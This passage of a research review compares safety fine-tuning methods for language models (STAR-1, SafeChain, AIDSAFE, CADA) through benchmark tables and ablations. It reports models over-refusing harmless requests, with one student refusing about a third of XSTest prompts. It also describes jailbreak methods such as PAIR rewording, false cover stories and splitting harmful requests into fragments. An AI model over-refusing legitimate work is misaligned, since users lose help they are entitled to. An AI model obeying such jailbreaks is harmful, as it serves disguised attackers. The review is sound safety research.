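| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

The gain in safety shrinks from 54.5 points for the smallest student to 27.7 for the largest, which Wang and colleagues attribute to larger models being safer before fine-tuning. This fits the figures, since fine-tuning cut unsafe answers by a similar proportion in every student, 85% for the smallest and 88% for each of the others.

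The students improved most on short, direct requests, by an average of 56 points on JBB-Behaviors and 47 on StrongREJECT. They gained 35 points on WildJailbreak and 21 on WildChat. The three largest students reached 100% on StrongREJECT, so that test can no longer be used to rank them. They did worst on WildChat, where 8% to 13% of their answers were still unsafe. That matters because WildChat is the only one of the four sets with prompts from real users.

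Every student also ended up safer than its chat version, with most of the difference coming from scores on WildJailbreak. The 32B student scored 93.6% on WildJailbreak and its chat version scored 69.6%, but the two were almost level on StrongREJECT. Since WildJailbreak is also the largest source of STAR-1's prompts, the lead might be smaller on other kinds of jailbreak.

The changes in average reasoning score, from −3.0 to +1.3 points, are mostly too small to interpret. AIME has 30 questions and counts for a fifth of the average, so one question moves the average by 0.7 points. Two more wrong answers on AIME account for 1.3 points of the 7B student's 3.0-point drop. MMLU-Pro is less noisy because it has about 12,000 questions, and no student's score on it changed by more than 1.3 points.

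### Better grades, safer students

Wang and colleagues ran their main ablations on the two smallest students. Each cell gives the safety rate for the 1.5B student and then for the 7B student:

| Training data | StrongREJECT | JBB-Behaviors | WildChat | WildJailbreak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 / 36.1 | 19.0 / 37.0 | 52.7 / 58.4 | 53.2 / 50.0 | 35.8 / 45.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 66.1 / 66.8 | 43.0 / 58.0 | 80.3 / 80.0 | 74.8 / 63.6 | 66.1 / 67.1 |
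| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 64.9 / 64.9 | 63.0 / 64.0 | 85.4 / 84.3 | 72.0 / 69.2 | 71.3 / 70.6 |
| STAR-1, medium grades | 72.8 / 93.3 | 81.0 / 92.0 | 79.7 / 76.2 | 70.4 / 74.0 | 76.0 / 83.9 |
| STAR-1, perfect grades | 93.3 / 99.0 | 96.0 / 98.0 | 87.0 / 88.4 | 84.8 / 87.6 | 90.3 / 93.3 |
| STAR-1, traces removed | 42.2 / 88.8 | 39.0 / 80.0 | 71.9 / 81.6 | 63.2 / 66.4 | 54.1 / 79.2 |

The medium-graded set also has 1,000 examples, with an average grade of 7.7 out of 10. Student models trained on it scored 11.9 points lower on safety than those trained on examples with perfect grades, and they did worse on all four tests.

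Data that GPT-4o graded higher was therefore better for training, but the experiment doesn't show which of the three grading scales mattered. One scale measures whether the trace and answer are themselves safe. A medium-graded set probably contains some partly harmful answers, and a student that copies them will be less safe however well the traces cite the policy. Three sets that each varied on only one scale would separate these effects.

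### The comparison with SafeChain

Wang and colleagues compare STAR-1 with SafeChain to argue that policy-cited traces are better than ordinary safety reasoning. Models fine-tuned on STAR-1's 1,000 examples were 25.2 points safer on average than models fine-tuned on 1,000 SafeChain examples, and 20.9 points safer than models fine-tuned on all 40,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to STAR-1's fine-grained reasoning about policies, which SafeChain lacks.

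But SafeChain differs from STAR-1 in several other ways. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, split equally among its four groups, two harmful and two harmless. A distilled 70B version of R1 wrote five responses to each prompt. The researchers kept a prompt only if Llama Guard classified all five responses as safe, then picked one of them at random.

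Half the prompts were therefore harmless before filtering, and the harmful ones presumably failed the filter more often, so a random sample of 1,000 SafeChain examples probably contains fewer than 500 harmful requests. All of STAR-1's requests are harmful. The filter also favours prompts that the generator handled safely every time, so the hardest requests tend to drop out. The 70B generator was also weaker than the full R1. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it responded safely to 55.3% of StrongREJECT prompts, against 84.7% for R1.

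STAR-1's lead over the full SafeChain set is over 30 points on the direct requests of StrongREJECT and JBB-Behaviors, about 16 on WildJailbreak and only 3 on WildChat. If the policies were responsible, the lead should be largest on requests that are hard to classify, where learned rules would help most, rather than on direct ones. A habit of refusing is enough for direct requests, and a dataset of harmful requests is a good way to teach it.

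The traces in the medium-graded STAR-1 set come from the same policy-based prompt, but on WildChat, models trained on them were slightly less safe than models trained on 1,000 SafeChain examples and clearly less safe than models trained on 40,000.

### Training without the traces

In another ablation, Wang and colleagues deleted the traces from STAR-1 and trained the students on the requests and answers alone. Safety fell by 36.2 points for the 1.5B student, 14.1 for the 7B student and 5.1 for the 8B student. The researchers suggest that larger models learn safe behaviour more easily without detailed reasoning.

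They then repeated the comparison on ordinary chat models, which answer without writing a trace first:

| Chat model | Before training | STAR-1 with traces | STAR-1 without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama 8B | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

All three models did better without the traces. Wang and colleagues think learning to write traces may disrupt the safe behavior these models had already learned. They describe this as a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier.

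A simpler reading of both results is that training works best when the examples look like the model's normal output. A reasoning model trained only on answers probably still writes the same kind of trace as before when tested, and that trace can lead it to a harmful answer. A chat model doesn't write a trace, so it doesn't have this problem. If so, reasoning models need examples of safe traces, but those traces might not need to cite a policy.

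None of these safety scores penalizes over-refusal. The Llama chat model trained without traces gave safe responses to every StrongREJECT and JBB-Behaviors prompt and to 99.6% of the jailbreaks, but a model that refused every prompt would score 100% on all three.

### Did the cited policies cause the gain?

Jiang and colleagues also compared training with and without traces, and got the opposite result. They kept SafeChain's 40,000 prompts but replaced the traces and answers with plain answers from GPT-3.5. The 7B student's safety rate on StrongREJECT was 95.2% with the plain answers and 53.4% with the original SafeChain data. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 96.8% with the plain answers and 61.2% with the original data.

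The student trained on plain answers became safer, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. The student trained on SafeChain scored 39.6%. The plain answers also came from a different model, GPT-3.5, and Jiang and colleagues attribute the extra safety to its strict moderation. Even so, the experiment shows that a reasoning model can learn to refuse harmful requests without training on safety traces, if there are enough examples.

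They found an even cheaper way to make these models safer, which needs no training at all. They forced the models to skip the trace by filling in an empty one, or to begin with a stock sentence saying that the request needs little thought. The table gives the results on WildJailbreak, next to the scores that Wang and colleagues report for the same models after STAR-1 training:

| Model | Normal trace | Stock sentence | Empty trace | Trained on STAR-1 |
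|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48.8 | 68.4 | 92.8 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.6 | 64.0 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Llama 8B | 48.8 | 70.8 | 96.8 | 92.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 54.8 | 81.2 | 97.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 57.2 | 92.4 | 98.8 | 93.6 |

An empty reasoning trace did slightly better than STAR-1 at every model size. On StrongREJECT, the empty trace raised the 7B model's score from 36.4% to 99.7%. The distilled models evidently still had a strong tendency to refuse, which their own reasoning was overriding. STAR-1's traces may work partly because they replace a long plan for carrying out the request with a few lines that lead to refusal.

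The stock sentence roughly tests how much brevity alone can achieve. It raised the 7B model to 94.2% on StrongREJECT, which is nearly enough for direct requests, but it helped much less against jailbreaks, except in the largest model. The content of STAR-1's traces therefore seems to help smaller student models resist jailbreaks, though the helpful part could be the cited rule or just the observation that the request is harmful.

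The columns are only loosely comparable. Both groups tested on 250 randomly sampled jailbreaks, but the samples may differ. Jiang and colleagues also graded the trace together with the answer, so an empty trace removes text that Llama Guard might have flagged. Results for some untrained models differ widely between the groups, with the 14B model scoring 42.8% on StrongREJECT in Jiang and colleagues' tests and 68.4% in Wang and colleagues'. Skipping the trace is not a substitute for training, because it gives up the reasoning that makes these models useful for mathematics and code.

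Neither the original STAR-1 paper nor the version published at AAAI in 2026 includes the experiment that would settle whether the policy text matters. In that experiment, R1 would write new traces for the same 1,000 requests, with the same instructions to consider compliance and helpfulness but no policy to cite. GPT-4o would then apply the same filter without the scale for relevant rules. If students trained on these traces were as safe as those trained on STAR-1 and refused no more harmless requests, the policy text would be adding nothing the benchmarks can detect. I would guess the difference is small on StrongREJECT, where almost any refusal training works, and larger on requests that fall under an exception in the policy.

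### The cost in over-refusal

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* that the distilled 7B model refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest prompts before training on STAR-1 and 36.4% afterwards.

Wang and colleagues noticed the problem too and tried to correct it with harmless examples. GPT-4o rewrote each of STAR-1's 1,000 requests as a harmless one with a similar structure. A request to find and threaten witnesses might become a question about how courts contact witnesses. R1 wrote a trace and an answer for each, and GPT-4o graded them from 1 to 5 for safety, quality of reasoning and willingness to answer. The 915 examples with full marks on all three went into the new training set.

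The researchers then trained two student models on STAR-1 plus 100, 500 or all 915 of these examples. GPT-4o classified the models' XSTest answers, and partial refusals received half credit.

With all 915 examples, the average XSTest score rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, and the average on the reasoning tests rose from 56.3% to 57.2%. The safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Unsafe answers therefore became about 60% more common, rising from 6.0% to 9.7%, while the gap between the XSTest average and 100% shrank by only 30%, although Wang and colleagues call this a modest compromise.

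López-Ávila and colleagues achieved a much better trade-off than STAR-1 by training on about 5,000 harmless counterparts to political requests, which nearly eliminated over-refusal with a similar loss of safety. Their test was easier, but the result suggests that STAR-1's 915 harmless examples may be too few to teach a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

STAR-1 students tell harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent, but much of what they learned was caution. The 7B student refuses nearly all direct harmful requests, but also about a third of XSTest's harmless ones. If policy-cited traces taught students where the boundary lies, training should have reduced harmful answers without causing so many refusals of harmless requests.

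### Harm that the request does not state

Fu and colleagues built a test in which the model has to infer that a request is harmful. They took 100 harmful requests from the public AdvBench set and had a language model split each one into fragments that don't state the whole request. The final instruction is always neutral and asks the tested model to describe the complete procedure based on the facts given.

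In an invented example, one fragment might mention that two people will testify on Monday and that somebody wants them to stay silent, while another describes how to trace a home address. Neither contains the full request, but together they imply a plan to intimidate witnesses. In the simplest version, the model combines two such fragments. A harder version has three fragments that depend on each other in sequence, and the hardest has four and requires the model to supply a connecting idea. As a control, the researchers also included the original request verbatim in the text.

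A judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning that the response fulfilled the harmful request, counted as unsafe. The table gives the share of safe responses from the distilled 7B model:

| Version of the request | Before training | After STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated word for word | 72.0 | 100.0 |
| Two fragments | 29.0 | 56.0 |
| Three fragments in sequence | 26.3 | 52.0 |
| Four fragments and a missing link | 47.5 | 57.0 |

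The model fine-tuned on STAR-1 was safe every time the request appeared in full, but 45% of its responses were unsafe when it had to infer the harm. The untrained model was unsafe about 66% of the time, so training did help. The untrained model may have scored relatively well on the hardest version only because it failed to reconstruct the request and so couldn't fulfil it.

Other models share this weakness. Fifteen leading models, including several from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 100% on short texts that stated the request and between 52% and 60% when they had to infer it. But the result still counts against the idea that STAR-1 teaches a student to check what it is about to do against a set of rules, because such a student would notice the problem once it had put the fragments together. A student would often miss the problem if it mainly recognised the wording of harmful requests.

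SafePath, another safety method for reasoning models, did better with the same 7B model. With SafePath, the model responded safely to 82.3% of the fragmented requests, but its over-refusal rate was slightly higher, at 41.2%.

### Other generators, other students

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* tests whether it matters which model writes the traces. The researchers took STAR-1's larger pool of 41,000 requests, along with its policies and generation prompt, and had seven reasoning models write new traces. Six were distilled versions of R1 with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and the seventh was Qwen's QwQ-32B. The researchers filtered the results with Llama Guard 3, then trained six chat models on each reasoning model's traces, which gave 42 combinations of reasoning model and chat model.

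The larger generators wrote fewer harmful responses to the training requests, but their students were not reliably safer. The table shows the share of successful attacks on WildJailbreak for three of the generators:

| Student | Before training | Qwen 1.5B generator | Qwen 7B generator | Llama 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 48.1 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 11.6 |
| Llama 1B | 18.7 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 11.0 |
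| Gemma 1B | not given | 18.2 | 24.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.1 | 26.4 | 21.9 | 26.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 35.4 | 22.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 |

The three generators have almost identical averages across the six students, at 20% to 21%, but their results for individual students differ widely. The Llama generator produced the safest 14B student and by far the least safe Gemma student. A developer can't choose a generator by its size or its own safety record, and has to train and test the intended student.

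Generator size mattered more for general ability. The 14B student solved 77.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K after training on the Llama 8B traces, but 44.2% after training on the 1.5B model's. With the 1.5B traces, it also answered just 27.4% of a selection of multiple-choice questions correctly, which is close to chance. STAR-1's own students lost far less general ability, probably because they already wrote R1-style traces and trained on only 1,000 examples from R1 itself.

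The student models became more resistant to persistent attacks after fine-tuning. When an attacking model could revise its prompt up to eight times, attacks on the 7B chat model succeeded 68% of the time before training on policy-cited traces and 18% after. For the 1B Llama model, the success rate fell only from 88% to 68%.

When a trained student gave an unsafe response, it still tended to include the kind of reasoning it had learned from the generator, so a trace does not guarantee a safe answer. The failures were also often inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt, the student gave mostly safe ones to many of the prompts it had failed on a single try.

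The researchers suspected that the unsafe responses came from the student's behaviour before training. To test this, they ran each response through the trained student and the original model and measured the cosine similarity between the two models' internal activations at the last token. Unsafe responses tended to have higher similarity. Choosing the least similar of eight responses cut successful attacks by an average of 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on StrongREJECT, with some loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The researchers conclude that the original model's behaviour persists beneath the new reasoning. The evidence fits that conclusion, but choosing the least similar response may just be a way of choosing a refusal. Training mostly taught the students to refuse, so the trained and original models should differ most on refusals.

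The inconsistency remained after the researchers added reinforcement learning, the stage of OpenAI's recipe that STAR-1 leaves out. Choosing among eight responses in the same way still cut successful attacks by 35% on WildJailbreak and 48% on StrongREJECT.

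## AIDSAFE: models revise a trace in turns

STAR-1 needs R1, a large reasoning model, to write its traces. In May 2025, Kumarage and colleagues, a group led by Amazon researchers, tried to get policy-cited traces from an ordinary chat model instead. They wanted to avoid the cost of a capable reasoning model, and they worried that even a strong model working alone would misread vague or conflicting policies. In their pipeline, AIDSAFE, copies of one model draft a trace, correct it in turns and tidy up the result. The idea comes from multi-agent debate, in which models that criticised each other's answers became more reliable at tasks such as mathematics.

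### From request to refined trace

Every agent in the pipeline is Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. A harmful request goes through four stages:

1. An agent lists the user's likely intentions, explicit and implicit, innocent and malicious. It doesn't have the policies yet.
2. An agent receives the request, the list of intentions and all five policies. It writes a few reasoning steps and a draft answer.
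3. Two agents take turns reviewing the draft against the policies. Each one either adds or corrects steps and rewrites the answer, or writes "I agree with the previous agent", which ends the discussion. Otherwise it ends after three rounds.
4. A refiner reads the whole transcript. It removes steps that are repetitive, deceptive or inconsistent with the policies, puts the rest in order as first-person thoughts, and writes the final answer.

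The refiner shortens the average trace from about 900 tokens to 600. Kumarage and colleagues included it partly because they expected models trained on repetitive traces to refuse too much.

One published trace concerns a user who asks how to get away with a hit and run. It cites the illegal-activity policy, then notes that the user may be curious or may want to report a crime, which shows the influence of the list of intentions. It concludes that the stated aim is unacceptable either way. The planned answer is a safe completion that tells the user to stay at the scene of an accident, or to get legal advice if they have already left.

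Another published trace, which is worse, responds to a user who is angry with a boss and wants to insult the boss's race in front of colleagues. The trace correctly cites the policy on hate and harassment, but then links the risk of being fired to the policies on physical harm and fraud, which are irrelevant to it. It still has ten steps after the refiner has removed the less important ones. A prompt that contains every policy and asks each agent for additions probably encourages this, since naming another policy is an easy way to add something.

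STAR-1's filter might have discarded that trace, but AIDSAFE repairs traces and has no stage that discards them. This avoids the risk that a strict filter keeps mostly easy requests, but any fault the refiner misses goes into the training data. The choice of generator also matters because, as Kumarage and colleagues warn, a model with strict safety training may refuse to discuss a harmful request at all, which ends the deliberation.

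### What the quality scores measure

To see whether the extra stages were worth it, the researchers also prompted Mixtral once per request and saved its trace and answer. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, graded both sets from 1 to 5:

| Score | Single prompt | AIDSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the trace to the request | 4.66 | 4.68 |
| Coherence of the trace | 4.93 | 4.96 |
| Completeness of the trace | 4.86 | 4.92 |
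| Faithfulness of the trace to the policies | 3.85 | 4.27 |
| Faithfulness of the answer to the policies | 4.85 | 4.91 |
| Faithfulness of the answer to the trace | 4.99 | 5.00 |

Only one score changed much. The others had almost no room to rise, and model graders tend to give high scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had 12 judge models rate answers to 5,000 prompts. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale, so good and bad answers often tied. Ratings of the same answer also varied between runs, and even the most consistent judges gave an answer their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Averaging over thousands of traces removes most of that variation but not the bunching, so AIDSAFE's traces could be noticeably more coherent than the table suggests, or no better at all.

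To score faithfulness, Claude received the policies, the request and the trace. A 1 means the trace contradicts or ignores the policies, and a 5 means it follows them without deviation. The rubric doesn't cover whether the trace cites the right policy or describes it correctly. The trace about the boss cites two irrelevant policies but breaks none, so it could still score well. STAR-1's relevance scale is better suited to catching this because it takes off points for unnecessary rules.

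The researchers also graded the traces at each stage, on the BeaverTails prompts and on prompts from another safety dataset, DataAdvisor. These are the scores for faithfulness to the policies:

| Prompts | First trace | After the review rounds | After the refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 4.07 | 4.31 | 4.27 |
| DataAdvisor | 4.22 | 4.47 | 4.24 |

On BeaverTails, the first trace scored 4.07 before any agent had reviewed it, against 3.85 for the single prompt. The obvious difference between the two is the list of intentions, so that one step, which takes little compute, may account for about half of the total gain. The review rounds added 0.24. The refiner then lowered the score slightly on BeaverTails and removed nearly all of the rounds' gain on DataAdvisor. Judging by these figures, the refiner mainly made the traces shorter, although Kumarage and colleagues credit it with improving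 adherence to the policies.

In a separate test, Claude and a second judge, Cohere's Command, compared AIDSAFE's trace with the single-prompt trace for each request and picked the better one. Both picked AIDSAFE's more often. But their instructions were to grade for thorough reasoning about the policies, which favours a trace that several agents have added to.

Using a second company's model guards against biases specific to Claude, but not against those the two models share. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic wording and the order of the answers sway models that judge safety, and that panels of judges were still not fully robust to either. Kumarage and colleagues shuffled the answers to deal with the order bias. They also got similar results with a three-point scale and a reversed one, which suggests that Claude's grading was stable but can't show that it was right. They didn't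 compare the scores with human ones, arguing that human evaluation is slow and expensive, and that people find it hard to agree on the quality of reasoning when there is no known correct answer.

### Training two chat models

The dataset combined 5,000 safety examples with 5,000 general ones, and 9,000 of the 10,000 were used for training. The general requests came from AlpaGasus, a filtered set of ordinary instructions. For these, the agents skipped the list of intentions and had the correct answer in their prompts, so they wrote traces that led to an answer they already had.

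The students were Mistral-7B (version 0.1, which the paper confusingly calls "Mixtral") and Qwen2.5-7B. Both are chat models rather than reasoning models. Mistral had little safety training and Qwen had a good deal. As a baseline, the researchers trained copies of both on the same kinds of request with the datasets' original answers and no traces. All figures are percentages, and higher is better:

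| Test | Mistral: before | Original answers | AIDSAFE | Qwen: before | Original answers | AIDSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, safe | 76.00 | 79.57 | 96.00 | 94.14 | 87.95 | 97.00 |
| WildChat, safe | 31.00 | 33.50 | 85.95 | 95.50 | 59.42 | 96.50 |
| StrongREJECT jailbreaks, safe | 51.09 | 67.01 | 94.04 | 72.84 | 59.48 | 95.39 |
| XSTest, not refused | 98.80 | 87.60 | 91.84 | 99.20 | 98.00 | 93.60 |
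| MMLU subset, correct | 35.42 | 31.38 | 34.51 | 75.78 | 55.73 | 60.52 |

Mistral's average score over the three safety tests rose from 52.7% to 92.0%. Amazon Science's *Multiagent AI for generating chain-of-thought training data* reports a 96% increase in its average safety, which is the mean of three relative increases of 26%, 177% and 84%. Qwen was already safe on direct requests, so its only large gain was against jailbreaks. The jailbreak test wraps the 313 StrongREJECT prompts in 12 known jailbreak techniques, none of which appeared in the training data.

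Mistral's 55-point gain on WildChat is hard to attribute to particular rules, since much of that test probably concerns sexual content, which AIDSAFE's policies don't mention. The student may have learned to be more cautious in general, or to copy the way Mixtral handles such requests.

AIDSAFE wrote new answers as well as traces, so better answers could explain much of the gap in the comparison with the original answers. Kumarage and colleagues didn't test the new answers without the traces. When Wang and colleagues ran that test on STAR-1, keeping its answers and deleting only the traces, their chat models became slightly safer.

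Both students refused more harmless requests after training on AIDSAFE's data. Refusals on XSTest rose from 1.2% to 8.2% for Mistral and from 0.8% to 6.4% for Qwen. These rates are not directly comparable with those of STAR-1's students, though they look lower, because AIDSAFE's grader was told not to count partial answers as refusals, while Wang and colleagues gave partial answers only half credit.

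Qwen also lost 15 points on five subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The traces are unlikely to be the main cause, because Qwen lost 20 points when it trained without them. Kumarage and colleagues blame forgetting and the rise in refusals. Some of the loss could also come from the format, since the grader marked an answer wrong unless it gave one clear letter.

### Why single-prompt traces led to more refusals

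In the most informative experiment, Kumarage and colleagues trained students on the traces from the single prompt. These students were about as safe as those trained on AIDSAFE's traces but refused clearly more of XSTest's harmless requests. The researchers conclude that these students had overfitted to incomplete, surface-level reasoning about the policies.

If this explanation is right, the quality of a trace matters most for harmless requests, and a test that used only harmful requests would miss that effect. It is plausible, but the two training sets differed in more than depth of reasoning.

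One difference is the list of intentions, which makes the generator consider innocent reasons for a request. A student that learns to do the same should refuse fewer harmless requests. The list would help even if the agents never reviewed the draft.

The answers differ too. In several of AIDSAFE's published traces, the model plans to offer the user an alternative, such as safer ways to get rid of rats for somebody who asks how to make poison. If the single-prompt answers contained more stock refusals, those alone could have made the fine-tuned model refuse harmless prompts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models on safety answers with and without the opening apology. Mistral-7B answered 49% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the training answers had both an apology and a reason, and 75% when they had only the reason. Without the apology in its training answers,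 it also complied with slightly more harmful requests, though at most 6% on either of two tests.

The same experiments also give Kumarage and colleagues some support, because models seem to learn the boundary better from specific reasoning than from generic reasoning. Mistral answered 83% of the harmless prompts when the reasons named the dangerous act in the request, and 69% when they referred vaguely to "such a request".

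Longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce over-refusal. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) trained four reasoning models on long traces, short traces or traces that followed a fixed template of harm categories. All three gave broadly similar safety. With short traces instead of long ones, over-refusal rose from 6.7% to 12.0% in one 7B model but fell from 10.7% to 6.0% in a 14B model. Template reasoning is very superficial, but over-refusal was lower with it than with long traces in one of the four models, and at most one percentage point higher in another.

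Thorough reasoning about policies might even make over-refusal worse. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a STAR-1 student that refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed", and suggests that reasoning from external policies can make a model too conservative. But this is a single case, and the student may simply have reacted to the word.

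It is also unclear whether the pipeline needs more than one agent. The two reviewers are the same model with the same instructions, so the arrangement is close to one model revising its own work. Research on debate outside safety is discouraging. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found in *The Cost of Consensus* that teams of identical small models did no better on hard mathematics and exam questions than models that revised their answers alone, and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate lost its advantage when single models were given the same computation for independent attempts, and nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange.

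Safety may be different, since *RedDebate* (2025) reports that debate produced safer answers than self-critique with a similar token budget. AIDSAFE's agents also edit a shared draft instead of voting on an answer, so none of these results applies directly to it.

A better test would be to train three students on the existing drafts, one on the first traces, one on the reviewed traces and one on the refined traces, to see which stage reduces over-refusal. Training a fourth student on drafts that a single agent had revised for three rounds would show whether a second agent helps.

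### Preference pairs that were too alike

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with preference training, which uses pairs of outputs for the same request. Kumarage and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO). If *a* is the selected output and *b* the rejected one, DPO lowers the loss

−log σ( β [ log( p_θ(a | x) / p_ref(a | x) ) − log( p_θ(b | x) / p_ref(b | x) ) ] ),

where p_ref is the student before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as *a* becomes more likely relative to *b*.

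The usual way to get such pairs is to sample several outputs from the student and rank them. The researchers did this with the fine-tuned Mistral on 3,000 new BeaverTails prompts, ranking the outputs by ShieldGemma's safety score. But the student followed the policies so consistently that the rejected traces adhered to them almost as well as the selected ones. DPO still trains the student to favor the selected trace over the rejected one, so it learns from whatever small differences remain. When all the outputs are safe, the top-ranked one may be the one with the least content.

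The results fit that account. Students trained on sampled pairs reached 100% on safety but answered as few as 51.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

The researchers added a second model, called an "ear-whisperer", to get rejected traces with real faults. It supplies misleading beliefs that are added to the student's prompt. The student's output with these beliefs in its prompt becomes the rejected example, and its ordinary output becomes the selected one. The method works less well on students with strong safety training because they are harder to mislead.

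Preference training with these pairs raised Mistral's safety on WildChat from 85.95% to 94.22% and improved its results on BeaverTails and the jailbreaks by about a point. But the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell from 91.84% to 80.67%, which means it refused more than twice as many as before. With sampled pairs, the share answered was far lower.

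## CADA: detailed rules compared with worked cases

STAR-1 and AIDSAFE write and check traces differently, but both give the generator a list of rules. Jin and colleagues compared detailed rules with a few short principles plus worked cases, in a study released in January 2026 and presented at the ACL conference that July. The principles with cases did better, and the team built a training method around the cases called CADA, for case-augmented deliberative alignment.

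### Statutes and precedents

Jin and colleagues compare detailed safety rules to statutes, which state the law in general terms, and worked cases to precedents, which show how the law applies to particular facts. Their example is a teacher who wants students to attack a simple website the teacher built and hosts. A model with a rule against generating cyberattacks would probably refuse to help. A better decision depends on context, such as whether the target is a controlled teaching site and how easily somebody could reuse the code against a real one. It's hard to write all of that into a rule in advance.

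Other researchers had already borrowed this idea from law. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) describes how court decisions gradually clarify a rule's edge cases as well as its core meaning as they accumulate. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) proposes retrieving past cases similar to a new one, selecting the informative ones, and inferring the verdict from them. *Case Repositories* (2023) describes how to build the collection of cases. Experts identify what matters in a field, and members of the public judge the cases.

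Jin and colleagues' cases are simpler illustrations, either curated or written by a model, that match at most the request's category of harm. Their comparison also differs from legal practice as Caputo sketches it in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, where a judge begins with statutory or constitutional rules and then turns to precedents. Jin and colleagues compared detailed rules without cases to short principles with cases. They didn't test detailed rules with cases, or short principles alone, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the cases from the effect of the shorter text.

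### The two prompts

Both prompts instruct the model to check its proposed answer for compliance, correctness and helpfulness, much as STAR-1's prompt does. The model then writes an analysis followed by a final response.

The rule prompt contains the four-tier policy text, including its exception for educational discussion and its default assumption of good intentions. The model must cite the relevant excerpts and decide according to the policies.

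The case prompt replaces this text with short principles, such as reflecting well on social norms and applicable law, and some cases. The published template has only a placeholder where the cases go, but an invented pair for fraud might read:

- A user about to go on holiday asks how pickpockets distract tourists. The assistant describes the common tricks and how to avoid them.
- A user asks how to keep a tourist talking while a friend takes the wallet. The assistant refuses.

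With this prompt, the model doesn't have to cite anything, and it decides according to "the safety of the request".

In an example from Jin and colleagues, a user asks Llama 3 8B, an ordinary chat model from Meta, about the assassination techniques of professional hitmen. The model refuses at once without a special prompt, and it also refuses with the case prompt. With the detailed rules, it classifies the request as violating none of them, generates a promise to be "informative and educational", and starts to describe the techniques.

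Jin and colleagues present the third output as correct reasoning, but the trace doesn't support the answer. It starts with the risk that the information could promote violence, moves to the user's possible educational purpose, and ends with a plan to give an informative but responsible response. The model then refuses. None of the paper's case-based traces, including this one, mentions a case. The cases may still have influenced the model, but readers can't tell how from the traces.

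### What the prompts did without training

In the first experiment, Jin and colleagues used the prompts alone on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model from Ruliad. They tested each model on the 313 StrongREJECT requests in plain form and under two jailbreaks. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewording the request in response to the target's answers. PAP-Misrepresentation wraps the request in a false account of who is asking or why.

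GPT-4o-mini scored the final responses with StrongREJECT's rubric. The table gives the average harm score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer:

| Model | Prompt | No attack | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.6 | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| | Detailed rules | 2.3 | 63.8 | 51.2 |
| | Cases | 0.0 | 58.2 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 1.2 | 31.6 | 35.5 |
| | Detailed rules | 0.5 | 50.1 | 42.0 |
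| | Cases | 0.2 | 48.0 | 32.3 |
| Deepthought-8B | None | 7.0 | 69.3 | 40.3 |
| | Detailed rules | 1.2 | 41.2 | 19.4 |
| | Cases | 0.2 | 38.5 | 13.5 |

The case prompt beat the rule prompt in all nine comparisons. For the Llama models, though, using either prompt often made more difference than which one was used. Under PAIR, the 8B model's harm score rose by 25 points with the rules and by 20 with the cases. Most of the increase therefore came from something the two prompts share, probably the instruction to write an analysis first. A chat model that normally refuses straight away then has to assess the user's cover story, and a weak model may assess it badly. STAR-1's chat models also did better without traces.

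Deepthought improved with either prompt. It normally reasons in labelled steps such as "problem understanding", "data gathering" and "solution proposal", and in the published example it does not consider whether it should help, a question that either prompt introduces.

The detailed rules also made all three models less helpful on XSTest's harmless requests. Jin and colleagues suggest that the rules draw attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. So the Llama models became more willing to help disguised attackers and less willing to help ordinary users. Misapplied rules could produce both changes, while caution alone would not.

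Jin and colleagues attribute the jailbreaks to the long list of hazards, which they say makes a model overlook anything that isn't on it. Their hitman example doesn't fit this well, since violent crime is the first hazard on the list. The exceptions in the rules may have done more harm than the hazards missing from the list. Jailbreak prompts often include a supposed educational purpose, and under the rules the model should allow educational discussion and assume good intentions. The same rule still forbids practical instructions. A capable model would take that into account, but Llama 3 8B may not.

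### Training on 500 examples

In the second experiment, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Deepthought and tested them without any special prompt. Each model wrote its own training traces, so generator and student were the same. The four conditions were no training, a stock refusal for every request, traces from the detailed rules, and traces from the case prompt. The harm scores were:

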